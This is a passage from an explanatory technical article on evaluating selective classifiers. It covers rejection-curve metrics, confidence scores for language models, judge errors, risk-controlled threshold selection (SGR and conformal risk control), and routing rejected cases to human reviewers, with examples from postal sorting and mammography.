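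They checked this on image and text classifiers by splitting test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and comparing each batch's area with that of the full test set. Both estimates came closer to the full-set area as the batches grew. A simpler lower bound called SELE, which Franc and colleagues had proposed as a training target, stayed too low and sometimes got worse. The comparison treats the full test set's area as the true value, so it doesn't measure how much that area may differ from the population's. Albzour and Lam cite the paper's warning about small samples as one reason for reporting AURC separately for each fold of their 917 cell images.

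AURC can also refer to areas calculated over different ranges of coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* tried to reproduce an earlier study that reported an AURC of 0.311 both for a yes/no flag and for a count that divides the flagged cases further. The two areas would be equal if the earlier study had stopped at 73.7% coverage, the flag's only threshold. But the study's oracle area, the area for a perfect ranking, was 0.068, which fits neither that range nor the full curve well. At the study's accuracy of 63%, a perfect ranking would score about 0.01 up to 73.7% coverage and about 0.08 over the full curve. The reproduction calculated the area both ways, and on the model and questions closest to the original, the main result held either way.

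### Fixed operating points

The area under a rejection curve includes coverages that a particular user will never choose. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), which studies rejection in medical classification, warns that a policy can have a favourable area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet be worse at 80%, the coverage at which it will be used. This happened in one of the paper's experiments.

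If the operating point is known, the evaluator can compare the curves there, either by fixing the coverage and reporting the selective risk or by fixing the accuracy and reporting the highest coverage that achieves it. In Cattelan and Silva's comparison, two networks that used maximum softmax probability as the confidence score could both reach a 2% error rate, but one accepted 61.9% of the images and the other only 36.2%. Traub and colleagues also recommend selective risk for this purpose, and suggest a partial AUGRC when only some coverages can be ruled out.

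Malware analysts have a fixed amount of time, so Herzog and colleagues measured how many of each month's errors were among the 400 apps the detector was least confident about. They also measured detection performance on the apps that a threshold set in advance would accept. The two measures ranked the detectors very differently, with a correlation below 0.4. The first counts all errors equally, while the second also falls when the system rejects malware it had correctly detected.

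A fixed target can also show that no score will be good enough. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, tested eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, and none put the right disease first in more than 4.6% of cases. If such a model answers only 10% of cases, even a perfect ranking gives at most 46% accuracy. This limit applies even to Qwen-32B, whose stated confidence had a high AUROC of 0.90 on these diseases.

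None of these measures accounts for some errors being more serious than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even when one makes its more serious errors with higher confidence, and that the system with the better AURC can be the worse one once errors are weighted by seriousness. The proof applies to any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, so AUROC and AUGRC have the same limitation. Replacing the 0-or-1 error with a graded loss helps, but the choice of loss can change which confidence score performs best. For example, when Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) identified molecules from their mass spectra in *When should we trust the annotation?*, uncertainty about the list of candidate molecules best predicted whether the top candidate was right, while uncertainty about the predicted chemical features best predicted how accurate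 those features were.

An evaluator can report several measures with little extra work, since all of them come from the same sorted list. Gogulapati, for instance, reports AUROC, AURC and the selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How often does a right answer outrank a wrong one? | AUROC |
| What is the average error rate among accepted cases, over all coverages? | AURC |
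| How much of that average is due to imperfect ranking? | E-AURC |
| How close is the ranking to perfect, for classifiers of different accuracy? | NAURC |
| What share of all cases become undetected errors, averaged over all coverages? | AUGRC |
| How reliable are the accepted answers at the coverage we will use? | Selective risk at that coverage |
| How many cases can the system handle within our error limit? | Highest coverage that meets the limit |
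| Which system does least harm when errors have different costs? | Average cost at the chosen threshold, including the cost of rejections |

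## Rejection curves for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. It works as a classifier if a person asks it to choose from a list, or asks an open question and marks the reply right or wrong. The evaluator then builds the rejection curve as before, but open questions make two steps harder. An open answer has no class score, so the evaluator has to choose among several kinds of confidence score. The same answer can also be worded in many ways, so someone has to judge whether each reply is correct.

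### Confidence scores for generated text

| Score | How to compute it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Option probability | Compare the probabilities of the tokens for the listed options, such as "A" and "B" | Needs a fixed list of options |
| Sequence probability | Average the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens | Depends on wording as well as content |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | Takes few distinct values |
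| Agreement | Sample several answers and find the share that match | Costs several runs per question |
| Internal reading | Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the network's internal values | Needs labelled answers and access to the network |

For an answer with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the sequence score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln P(t_k \mid \text{question}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

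Dividing by $n$ stops long answers from scoring low just because they have more tokens. But a model may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", so that each scores low even when the two together have most of the probability. Agreement avoids this if the evaluator counts both wordings as the same answer.

### Where the top-two margin survives

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a model scores each option of a multiple-choice question separately and picks the one with the highest score. The top-two margin is the gap between the two most likely options, as it was for the ten digits. For open questions, the answers from repeated samples can serve as the options. If eight samples give "Lima" five times and "Quito" three times, the margin is 2/8, or 0.25.

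With only two options, one has probability $p$ and the other $1-p$, so the margin is $|2p-1|$. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested this version on models that label images, some with accompanying text, as safe or unsafe. They ran seven models on two data sets, which gave 14 pairs, and put every input through 15 differently worded prompts. The average of the 15 probabilities determined the answer. They then compared three ways of ranking those answers and counted the pairs on which each had the lowest average error:

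| Score | Best at 50% to 100% coverage | Best at 90% to 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average probability | 11 pairs | 9 pairs |
| Spread (standard deviation) across the 15 prompts | 2 pairs | 5 pairs |
| Margin from one prompt | 1 pair | 0 pairs |

The difference comes from using one prompt instead of 15, rather than from the margin itself. Margin and entropy rank two-class cases identically, so a margin computed from the average would have tied with entropy on every pair. Weng and colleagues chose the single prompt for its probabilities on training data, and for two of the seven models it separated unsafe from safe inputs worse than chance.

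On all 14 pairs, the prompts made more mistakes on the tenth of inputs with the most spread than on the tenth with the least, so spread did contain information about errors. But it misses one kind of uncertainty. If all 15 prompts give a probability of 0.5, the spread is zero even though the model can't separate the options at all.

### Stated confidence comes in round numbers

A prompt can ask for confidence in words or numbers. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", so the curve has at most ten distinct thresholds. A scale from 0 to 100 offers 101 values, but *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested six models and found that each used only 15 to 28 of them. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68.4% of cases.

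No threshold on Gemini's stated confidence can therefore reject more than 31.6% of those cases without rejecting all of them. If the evaluator averages over the possible orders of tied cases, the curve is flat from 31.6% onwards, at the accuracy of the answers marked 100. The scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well in all six models. These results don't include full rejection curves, and newer models have since appeared. The 2026 experiments that report curves or the areas under them mostly use smaller open models.

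One remedy is to average the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The expected confidence is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91, although the model would probably write 95. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), this method raised the number of distinct scores from at most 12 to at least 630. To reach 98% accuracy, the system had to reject 28.1% of cases instead of 39.7%.

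*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead trains a separate readout of the model's confidence. On mathematics problems, the readout gave 372 usable thresholds and an AURC of 0.026. Two methods that rely on stated confidence gave 22 and 15 thresholds, with AURCs of 0.050 and 0.059. On programming problems the curves crossed, and one of the stated-confidence methods made fewer errors at very low coverage. More thresholds don't improve the ranking by themselves, because adding tiny random numbers to tied scores would produce hundreds of thresholds but, on average, the same curve.

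### Training a model to rank its answers

Luo and colleagues trained a model to give better stated confidence. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, and the training data were 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages. Some questions lacked the passages needed to answer them. The experiment compared three rewards:

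- *Correctness*: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- *Calibration*: the same, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 or 0).
- *Ranking*: $+\hat\alpha$ for a right answer and $-\hat\alpha$ for a wrong one, where $\hat\alpha$ is the weight that AURC gives to an answer at that position in the confidence order.

The ranking reward gives the largest penalty for confident errors and the most credit for confident right answers. AURC itself gives no credit for right answers, so Luo and colleagues added it. They ranked each answer among 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions.

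The table gives results on new questions of the same kind. The last two columns cover only questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong, so differences in accuracy don't affect those columns.

| Reward | AURC | ECE | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | – | – |
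| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Calibration | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.89 | 0.52 |

With the calibration reward, the calibration error nearly disappeared, but confidence scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found a similar result in content moderation. On one test, a model called Laya had a competitive Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome), but its confidence scores were poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

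The advantage of the ranking reward may be smaller than the 0.07 gap in the table. When Luo and colleagues repeated the test five times with some randomness in the answers, the average AURCs were 0.48 for ranking and 0.51 for calibration, a gap of 0.03.

Changing the score could matter more than changing the reward. The next table gives AURCs on the same kind of questions. Luo and colleagues retrained the calibration and ranking models for each score, but used the same correctness-trained model throughout.

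| Reward | Stated confidence | Sequence probability | Agreement among eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Calibration | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Ranking | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

With agreement as its confidence score, the correctness-trained model had a lower AURC than the model trained with the ranking reward had with stated confidence. However, agreement requires eight runs per question instead of one.

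Luo and colleagues also set a target of 75% accuracy on medical exam questions, a subject absent from the training. The correctness-trained model never reached it, because only 66.6% of its answers with a stated confidence of 1.0 were right. With thresholds chosen on separate questions, the calibration-trained model got 13 of 18 answers right (72.2%) at 1.4% coverage, and the ranking-trained model got 30 of 38 right (78.9%) at 3.0% coverage. The 95% Wilson intervals are 49% to 88% and 64% to 89%, so there are too few answers to show that either model meets the target or is more accurate than the other.

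### Confidence from internal activity

Each of a language model's many layers adds an adjustment to a running internal state. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) treats these adjustments as steps along a path and describes the path with eleven measures, such as how sharply it turns and whether each step points towards the path's endpoint. A probe then combines these measures with the top option's probability to predict whether the answer is wrong.

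The experiment covered nine models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and five tasks of 10,000 four-option questions each. The probe had a lower AURC than the top option's probability alone for 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. It helped most where the probability ranked answers badly. On a set of exam questions, it reduced the AURC from 0.505 to 0.287 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 0.111 to 0.109 for Qwen2.5-14B.

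For Qwen2.5-72B, when answers were ranked by the probability score, the error rate spiked at low coverage on all five tasks, so some of the most confident answers were wrong. The probe's curve had no such spike. Only about 20 of the 2,000 test answers remain at 1% coverage, but a spike that appears on every task is less likely to be due to chance.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on 8,000 labelled questions for each model and task, while the option probability used none. In preliminary tests on a task the probe wasn't trained on, it beat the option probability for only some combinations of model and task. A user would therefore probably need new labels for each new task.

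### Checking claims against evidence

A confidence score can also come from a second model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a language model splits a scientific claim into conditions, and a separate model estimates how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one. A condition's margin is its support score minus its contradiction score, and the claim's confidence is the largest absolute margin among its critical conditions.

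This margin measures the clearest piece of evidence, whereas the top-two margin measures doubt about the answer. If one critical condition has a margin of 0.95 and another has no evidence, the system answers "not enough information" with a confidence of 0.95.

The paper concludes that abstaining often halved the error rate, but its results conflict with this at the coverages it tabulates. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, all six language models had higher error rates at 90% and 80% coverage than with no rejection. GPT-5.2's error rate, for example, was 65.0% at full coverage, 67.5% at 90% and 65.6% at 80%. The increases are small, and they aren't six independent results because all six systems used the same evidence checker. The areas under the curves suggest that error rates fall at lower coverage.

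On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error rate fell from about 60% to 51% at 80% coverage. But the claims used in the test all seem to have had the same correct label. When the experimenters switched off the evidence check, the system gave every claim the same noncommittal answer and was 100% accurate. The test therefore can't show how well the score works on claims that the evidence supports or refutes.

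### Refusals as errors or rejections

A language model may decline to answer before anyone applies a threshold. Suppose it refuses 20 of 100 questions and gets 64 of the other 80 right. The start of its curve depends on what the evaluator does with the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Start of the curve |
|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 64% accuracy at 0% rejection |
| Count them as rejections | 80% accuracy at 20% rejection |
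| Leave them out | 80% accuracy at 0% rejection |

Leaving out refused questions makes a model that refuses hard ones look better than it is. Counting them as rejections allows a fair comparison, at rejection rates of 20% or more, with a model that answers every question.

This doesn't work if some questions have no supported answer, because refusing is then correct. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested how three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from retrieved passages. The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When the answer was missing, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When Setiawan altered one passage to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error.

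A stricter version of the system also asked each model to answer from memory and refused if a confident answer from memory conflicted with the passages. The models' confidence in their answers from memory averaged 91 out of 100. Moving the cut-off for "confident" from 50 to anywhere between 0 and 80 changed the results by at most 0.3 percentage points. This is consistent with the fairly good rankings in *Rescaling confidence*, because a cut-off of 80 has little effect if nearly all the scores are higher, even if answers marked 100 are more accurate than those marked 90.

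The stricter system also shows how refusals can distort a measure. It gave every refusal a confidence of zero. When the answer was missing, it correctly refused almost every time, yet its ECE was 0.95, close to the worst possible value, because Setiawan's calculation counted each refusal as a correct decision made with almost no confidence. The AURC is distorted too, because it puts these correct refusals at the bottom of the ranking. The zero means "do not use this answer" and doesn't estimate whether refusing was right. To evaluate refusals as decisions, the system needs a separate score for its confidence in refusing.

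### When the judge makes mistakes

Software can check a multiple-choice letter or run a program against tests. For other open answers, evaluators often use a *judge*, a second language model that compares the answer with a reference answer. Suppose the judge passes a share $f$ of wrong answers and fails a share $m$ of right ones. If these rates are the same at every level of confidence, a true selective accuracy of $A$ appears as

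$$A_{\text{measured}} = f + (1-f-m)\,A.$$

With $f = 0.10$ and $m = 0.05$, the judge's errors flatten a curve that truly rises from 70% to 100%, but the measured curve still rises, from 69.5% to 95%.

The danger is greater if the judge's errors depend on something that also affects confidence, such as length. Suppose 500 long answers and 500 short ones are each 70% correct, and the long ones have higher confidence scores. If the judge marks half of the wrong long answers as correct and makes no other mistakes, the long answers appear 85% correct. Rejecting the short ones then seems to raise accuracy from 77.5% to 85%, while the true accuracy stays at 70%.

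Some confidence scores use answer length directly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) combined agreement among samples with other signals, including two measures of answer length, on 100 questions. Of the 50 most confident answers, 47 were right, compared with 6 of the next 25 and 9 of the last 25. The score clearly separated the top half from the rest, but the other two groups are too small to rank reliably. The paper fitted and tested the score on the same 100 questions, though it used cross-validation so that each answer was scored by a fit that excluded it. If a judge that favoured certain lengths had marked the answers, the score could have learned that bias.

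Luo and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters by having three models mark the same answers. The table gives average AURCs over four sets of questions unlike those used in training.

| Reward | Judged by Llama-3.1-8B | Judged by Qwen2.5-32B | Judged by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Calibration | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Ranking | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

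The order of the three rewards was the same with every judge, but the ranking reward's lead over calibration shrank from 0.04 to 0.01. Replacing the judge changed the AURC by up to 0.13, much more than replacing the reward did. The consistent order is reassuring, but the judges could share a bias, and the comparison doesn't show which judge is most accurate.

An evaluator can check whether the judge's error rates vary with confidence by having people mark a sample of answers from both ends of the confidence ranking, without showing them the scores or the judge's verdicts. If the error rates are similar at both ends, solving the formula for $A$ gives a corrected curve. If they differ, the evaluator needs a separate correction for each level of confidence, or more answers marked by people.

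## Choosing a threshold and guaranteeing an error rate

A rejection curve shows every available trade-off between accuracy and rejections, but a working system needs a single threshold. The user can assign a penalty to each rejection and each error, then choose the threshold that minimises the total. Alternatively, the user can set a maximum selective risk and accept as many cases as that limit allows. A user whose reviewers have limited time can instead limit rejections and tolerate the errors that remain.

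The relative harm of errors and rejections is the most informative of these inputs but often the hardest to specify. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. It is hard to say how many unnecessary handovers are as bad as one driving error.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a rejection costs $c_r$, an error costs $c_e$ and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being wrong, accepting it costs $p\,c_e$ on average and rejecting it costs $c_r$. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

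$$p > \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule. If a person's reading of an envelope costs 1 and a misdirected letter costs 20, the office should reject every reading with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. (The cost of a rejection should include any mistakes the human reader makes.)

The 5% is a local error rate, which applies to the envelopes at the threshold. It isn't the selective risk, which is an average over all accepted envelopes. Suppose the machine's 60 misreadings fall as follows, evenly spread within each group:

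| Envelopes, from most confident | Misread | Local error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Next 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Next 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Next 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Last 100 | 30 | 30% |

Chow's rule accepts the first two groups. The next table compares this choice with a ceiling of 150 rejections and a ceiling of 5% on the selective risk:

| Rule | Accepted | Misread among accepted | Selective risk | Total cost |
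|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule, costs 1 and 20 | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | 460 |
| At most 150 rejections | 850 | 23 | 2.7% | 610 |
| At most 5% selective risk | 960 | 48 | 5% | 1,000 |

An office that confused the two kinds of 5% would accept 60 envelopes from the last group, where 30% of readings are wrong, because the very safe readings at the top keep the average error rate down. The office's total cost would be 1,000, the same as if people read all the mail.

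Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that for each of the three goals, the best system accepts cases whose chance of error is below some cut-off and rejects those above it. Only the cut-off depends on the goal. With a ceiling on selective risk, the cut-off is at or above the ceiling. If many cases lie exactly at the cut-off, the system may have to accept a random fraction of them, as with the 60 envelopes here.

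If the scores are calibrated, the office can apply Chow's rule by setting the threshold at 0.95. Otherwise, it can use labelled cases to calculate the total cost at each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest cost.

### Why the chosen point looks too good

A threshold chosen on the test cases may have a low measured error partly because of luck. Suppose the true selective risk at a threshold is 4%, and the threshold accepts 100 test cases. Those cases have a 23% chance of containing at most two errors, which would make the threshold appear to meet a 2% target. If ten thresholds all had this true risk and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would appear to meet the target would be 93%. Thresholds on a single curve share most of their cases, so the actual chance is lower, but it still rises with each extra threshold.

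Pointwise confidence intervals give no guarantee for a threshold that an evaluator picks after comparing several, as Sesia and Svetnik (2025) point out in *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon*.

### A guarantee for one fixed threshold

The calculation is simple if the evaluator fixes the threshold before seeing any of the labels. Suppose the evaluator wants to certify a selective risk of at most 2% with 95% confidence. If the true risk were 2%, the chance of finding no errors among $n$ accepted cases would be $0.98^n$. This first falls below 5% at 149 cases, since

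$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3.$$

So 149 accepted cases without an error are enough. At 80% coverage, the evaluator would have to label about 186 cases to get them. One error raises the requirement to 236 accepted cases, and two errors raise it to 313.

More generally, if $n$ accepted cases contain $k$ errors, the upper confidence limit $b$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta,$$

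where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of being wrong, here 5%. This is a one-sided version of the Clopper–Pearson interval. For the 800 accepted envelopes with 16 misreadings, the measured risk is 2%, but the upper limit is about 3.0%.

### The guaranteed-risk algorithm

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv combined this bound with a search for the threshold, in an algorithm they called *selection with guaranteed risk* (SGR). The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled cases, a target risk and a value of $\delta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

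1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the accepted cases and calculate the upper limit $b$, using $\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
3. If $b$ is below the target, try a lower threshold. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Halve the search range each time, and stop after $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ looks.

Dividing $\delta$ by the number of looks is a *Bonferroni correction*. If each of ten bounds has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%.

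With the 1,000 envelopes, a target of 3% and $\delta$ = 5%, the search has ten looks. The first five are:

| Look | Accepted | Misread | Upper limit | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 1.8% | Accept more |
| 2 | 750 | 12 | 3.2% | Accept fewer |
| 3 | 625 | 6 | 2.5% | Accept more |
| 4 | 687 | 8 | 2.7% | Accept more |
| 5 | 718 | 9 | 2.8% | Accept more |

The search will end with between 718 and 750 envelopes accepted. If the office read the 3% point directly off the curve, it would accept about 870, so the guarantee reduces coverage by at least 12 percentage points.

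The guarantee applies to the upper limit that the algorithm returns, not to the target. According to the paper, the two can be far apart if the confidence scores rank cases badly, so the user should check the limit.

The correction also has a gap, because the proof treats each threshold the search examines as fixed, when all but the first depend on earlier results. At the second look, the search accepts either 750 or 250 envelopes, depending on the first result, and later looks branch further, so it could reach far more than ten thresholds. A strict correction would count all of them. For a 2% target with 1,000 cases, a threshold would then need 491 accepted cases without an error, instead of 263.

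The published tests show no sign of harm from this gap. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a strict $\delta$ of 0.1% and reported results for 38 combinations of network, task and target. In all of them, the error on separate test images stayed below the returned limit. For ImageNet, they used about 25,000 images to choose each threshold and as many to test it. The best-known result is for *top-5* error, where an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. With a 2% target, ResNet-50 accepted 59% of the test images and the older VGG-16 accepted 54%. When only the top answer counted, ResNet-50 accepted just 26%.

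These figures are now mainly of historical interest. With Cattelan and Silva's normalised score, EfficientNet-V2-XL accepted more than twice as many images as ResNet-50 at a 2% error rate on top answers, although that rate was measured rather than guaranteed.

### Other ways to allow for the search

An evaluator can avoid the gap by listing all the candidate thresholds before seeing the labels and dividing $\delta$ by their number. For Gogulapati's 315 combinations, this left each with a $\delta$ of about 0.016%. Certifying a 5% error rate at that level takes at least 171 accepted images without an error, which explains why Gogulapati could not certify any threshold for the weaker scores with only 250 calibration images.

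*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the same correction but also offers an alternative. The evaluator chooses a threshold on one set of labelled cases and certifies it on another. The evaluator tests only one threshold on the second set, so no correction is needed, and 149 accepted cases without an error are again enough for a 2% limit. The drawback is that the cases used to choose the threshold can't also be used to certify it.

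Sesia and Svetnik favour *fixed-sequence testing*, which uses all the labelled cases for certification. The evaluator tests thresholds in an order set in advance, for example from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full $\delta$ because the evaluator can end up with a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The sequence shouldn't start with a threshold so strict that it accepts too few cases to pass.

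They developed this method to select low-risk cancer patients, for example for a trial of less intensive treatment in which at most 10% of participants should have an adverse event within three months. In their comparison, fixed-sequence testing generally selected more patients than a confidence band covering all thresholds at once, but fewer than separate intervals for each threshold, which give no guarantee.

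### Conformal risk control

*Conformal risk control* uses labelled cases to choose a setting for which the expected loss on the next case is at most a target $\alpha$. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting $\lambda$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat R_n$ is the average loss on $n$ labelled cases and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the possibility that the next case has the worst possible outcome.

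SGR limits the chance of choosing a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target. Conformal risk control instead limits the expected risk, which is averaged over both the labelled cases and the new one, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If half of all calibration sets led to a risk of 1% and half to a risk of 3%, the procedure would meet a 2% target, but an office calibrates only once and might get the 3%. In one test on images of growths in the gut, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss at most 10% of the relevant pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so it probably exceeded 10% in nearly half of them. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images.

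The method also requires that the loss on a case never rises as the setting becomes more cautious, which is true of the generalized risk. With 1,000 envelopes and a 2% target, the formula allows 19 misreadings among the accepted envelopes, since (19 + 1)/1,001 is just under 2%. The office could then accept about 825 envelopes, with a selective risk of 2.3%.

Selective risk doesn't meet the condition, as the dips in the ten-case curve showed. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) handles this by assigning a loss of 1 to an accepted error, 0 to an accepted correct answer and $\alpha$ to a rejection. The expected loss is then at most $\alpha$ exactly when the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. The guarantee must include an allowance for instability, which depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one labelled case is removed.

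Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a 90% accuracy target. The estimated allowance was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the allowance and slightly above it with the allowance. A method with a high-probability guarantee was much more conservative. The allowance came from a bootstrap estimate that has no proven guarantee of its own. The allowance should be divided by the coverage to convert it into selective risk, so it matters more when the system accepts few cases. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) takes another approach, but its guarantee holds only as the number of labelled cases grows without limit.

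### Identifying molecules

In March 2026, Jürgens and colleagues applied SGR to identifying molecules from their mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. For each spectrum, their systems rank up to 256 candidate molecules from chemical databases. The strongest system, which combined five transformer networks, ranked the correct molecule first for only 17% of the spectra, but placed it among the first 20 for 57%.

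They divided 17,556 test spectra into two halves, one for choosing thresholds and one for evaluation, and set $\delta$ to 0.1%. The table shows the coverage for three definitions of a correct answer:

| Target error rate | Correct molecule ranked first | Among the first 5 | Among the first 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no threshold found | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 28.1% | 64.9% |
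| 50% | 18.3% | 55.8% | 99.97% |

A chemist who wants a short list to examine can therefore use the system for many more spectra than one who needs a single answer. The error rates on the evaluation half were all below their targets, sometimes far below. With a 15% target for the first-ranked molecule, the system accepted only 1.8% of the spectra, or about 158, and 5.7% of those answers were wrong, a large gap because small accepted groups need a large safety margin.

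The guarantee may be weaker than it looks. The binomial bound assumes that the 17,556 spectra are independent, but they aren't, because they come from only 2,998 molecules.

### Future cases must resemble the test cases

SGR and the other binomial methods assume that the labelled cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. Conformal risk control needs only *exchangeability*, meaning that the labelled cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tightens the method but keeps this assumption. Both approaches also require the classifier to stay the same, and a change in the data like those described earlier can break the guarantee.

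The molecular benchmark shows how easily the assumption can fail in practice. Its candidate lists always include the correct molecule, whereas a chemist may be studying one that is missing from every database. The benchmark also limits each list to 256 candidates, while real lists can contain more than 20,000. When Jürgens and colleagues removed the limit, the share of spectra with the correct molecule ranked first fell from 17.8% to 14.7%. A laboratory with longer lists would need to choose its threshold again, using labelled spectra and candidate lists like its own.

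## Sending rejected cases to human reviewers

In most systems that reject cases, a person decides the rejected ones. The user then depends on the combined accuracy of the classifier and the person, which a rejection curve doesn't show.

Suppose a model gets 90% of 10,000 cases right. Rejecting the 2,000 least confident raises selective accuracy to 96%, so 7,680 of the 8,000 accepted answers are right. The model had 9,000 right answers in all, which leaves 1,320 among the rejected cases, or 66%. The overall result depends on how well the reviewers do on those 2,000 cases:

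| Reviewers' accuracy on the rejected cases | Right answers from reviewers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 96.8% |
| 95% | 1,900 | 95.8% |
| 80% | 1,600 | 92.8% |
| 66% | 1,320 | 90.0% |

If $r$ is the rejection rate, $A$ the selective accuracy, $h$ the reviewers' accuracy on the rejected cases and $m$ the model's accuracy on the same cases, then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = (1-r)A + rh, \qquad \text{gain over the model alone} = r(h-m).$$

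The curve gives $A$ and $m$, but $h$ has to come from testing the reviewers on rejected cases. Their accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor substitute, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose reviewers would get 95% of all 10,000 cases right but only 80% of the rejected ones. A manager who puts 95% into the formula expects an overall accuracy of 95.8% and gets 92.8%. This is lower than the 95% reviewers would get by reading every case, although they now read only a fifth as many.

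Rejecting a few more cases helps only if reviewers are more accurate on those cases than the model is. In the previous section's postal example, the machine misread 8% of the envelopes ranked 701st to 800th by confidence. If human readers misread 10% of those envelopes, sending the envelopes for review would add errors.

### Unreadable addresses

The US Postal Service (USPS) still sorts mail this way. When a machine can't read an address, the facility sends an image of it to the Remote Encoding Center in Salt Lake City, where employees work out the destination. According to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), the center receives about 2.3 million images a day and has more than 730 employees. If all of them keyed addresses for eight hours a day, five days a week, each would have six or seven seconds per image.

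In the 1990s, USPS sorting machines could read fewer than half of the addresses, and at the peak USPS had 55 centers where people read the rest. By 2024 the machines could read about 99%, and only the Salt Lake City center remained. These percentages measure how many addresses the machines accept, not how many they read correctly. They include addresses that a machine reads confidently but wrongly, which are not sent to a human reviewer.

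### Mammograms and Pap smears

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a system that takes over some of one radiologist's decisions. A neural network gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer. The system classifies examinations that score below a lower threshold as normal and those that score above an upper threshold as suspicious. It refers the uncertain cases in between to the radiologist.

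They tested this on 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 without, from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. They weighted the results to match the actual screening population:

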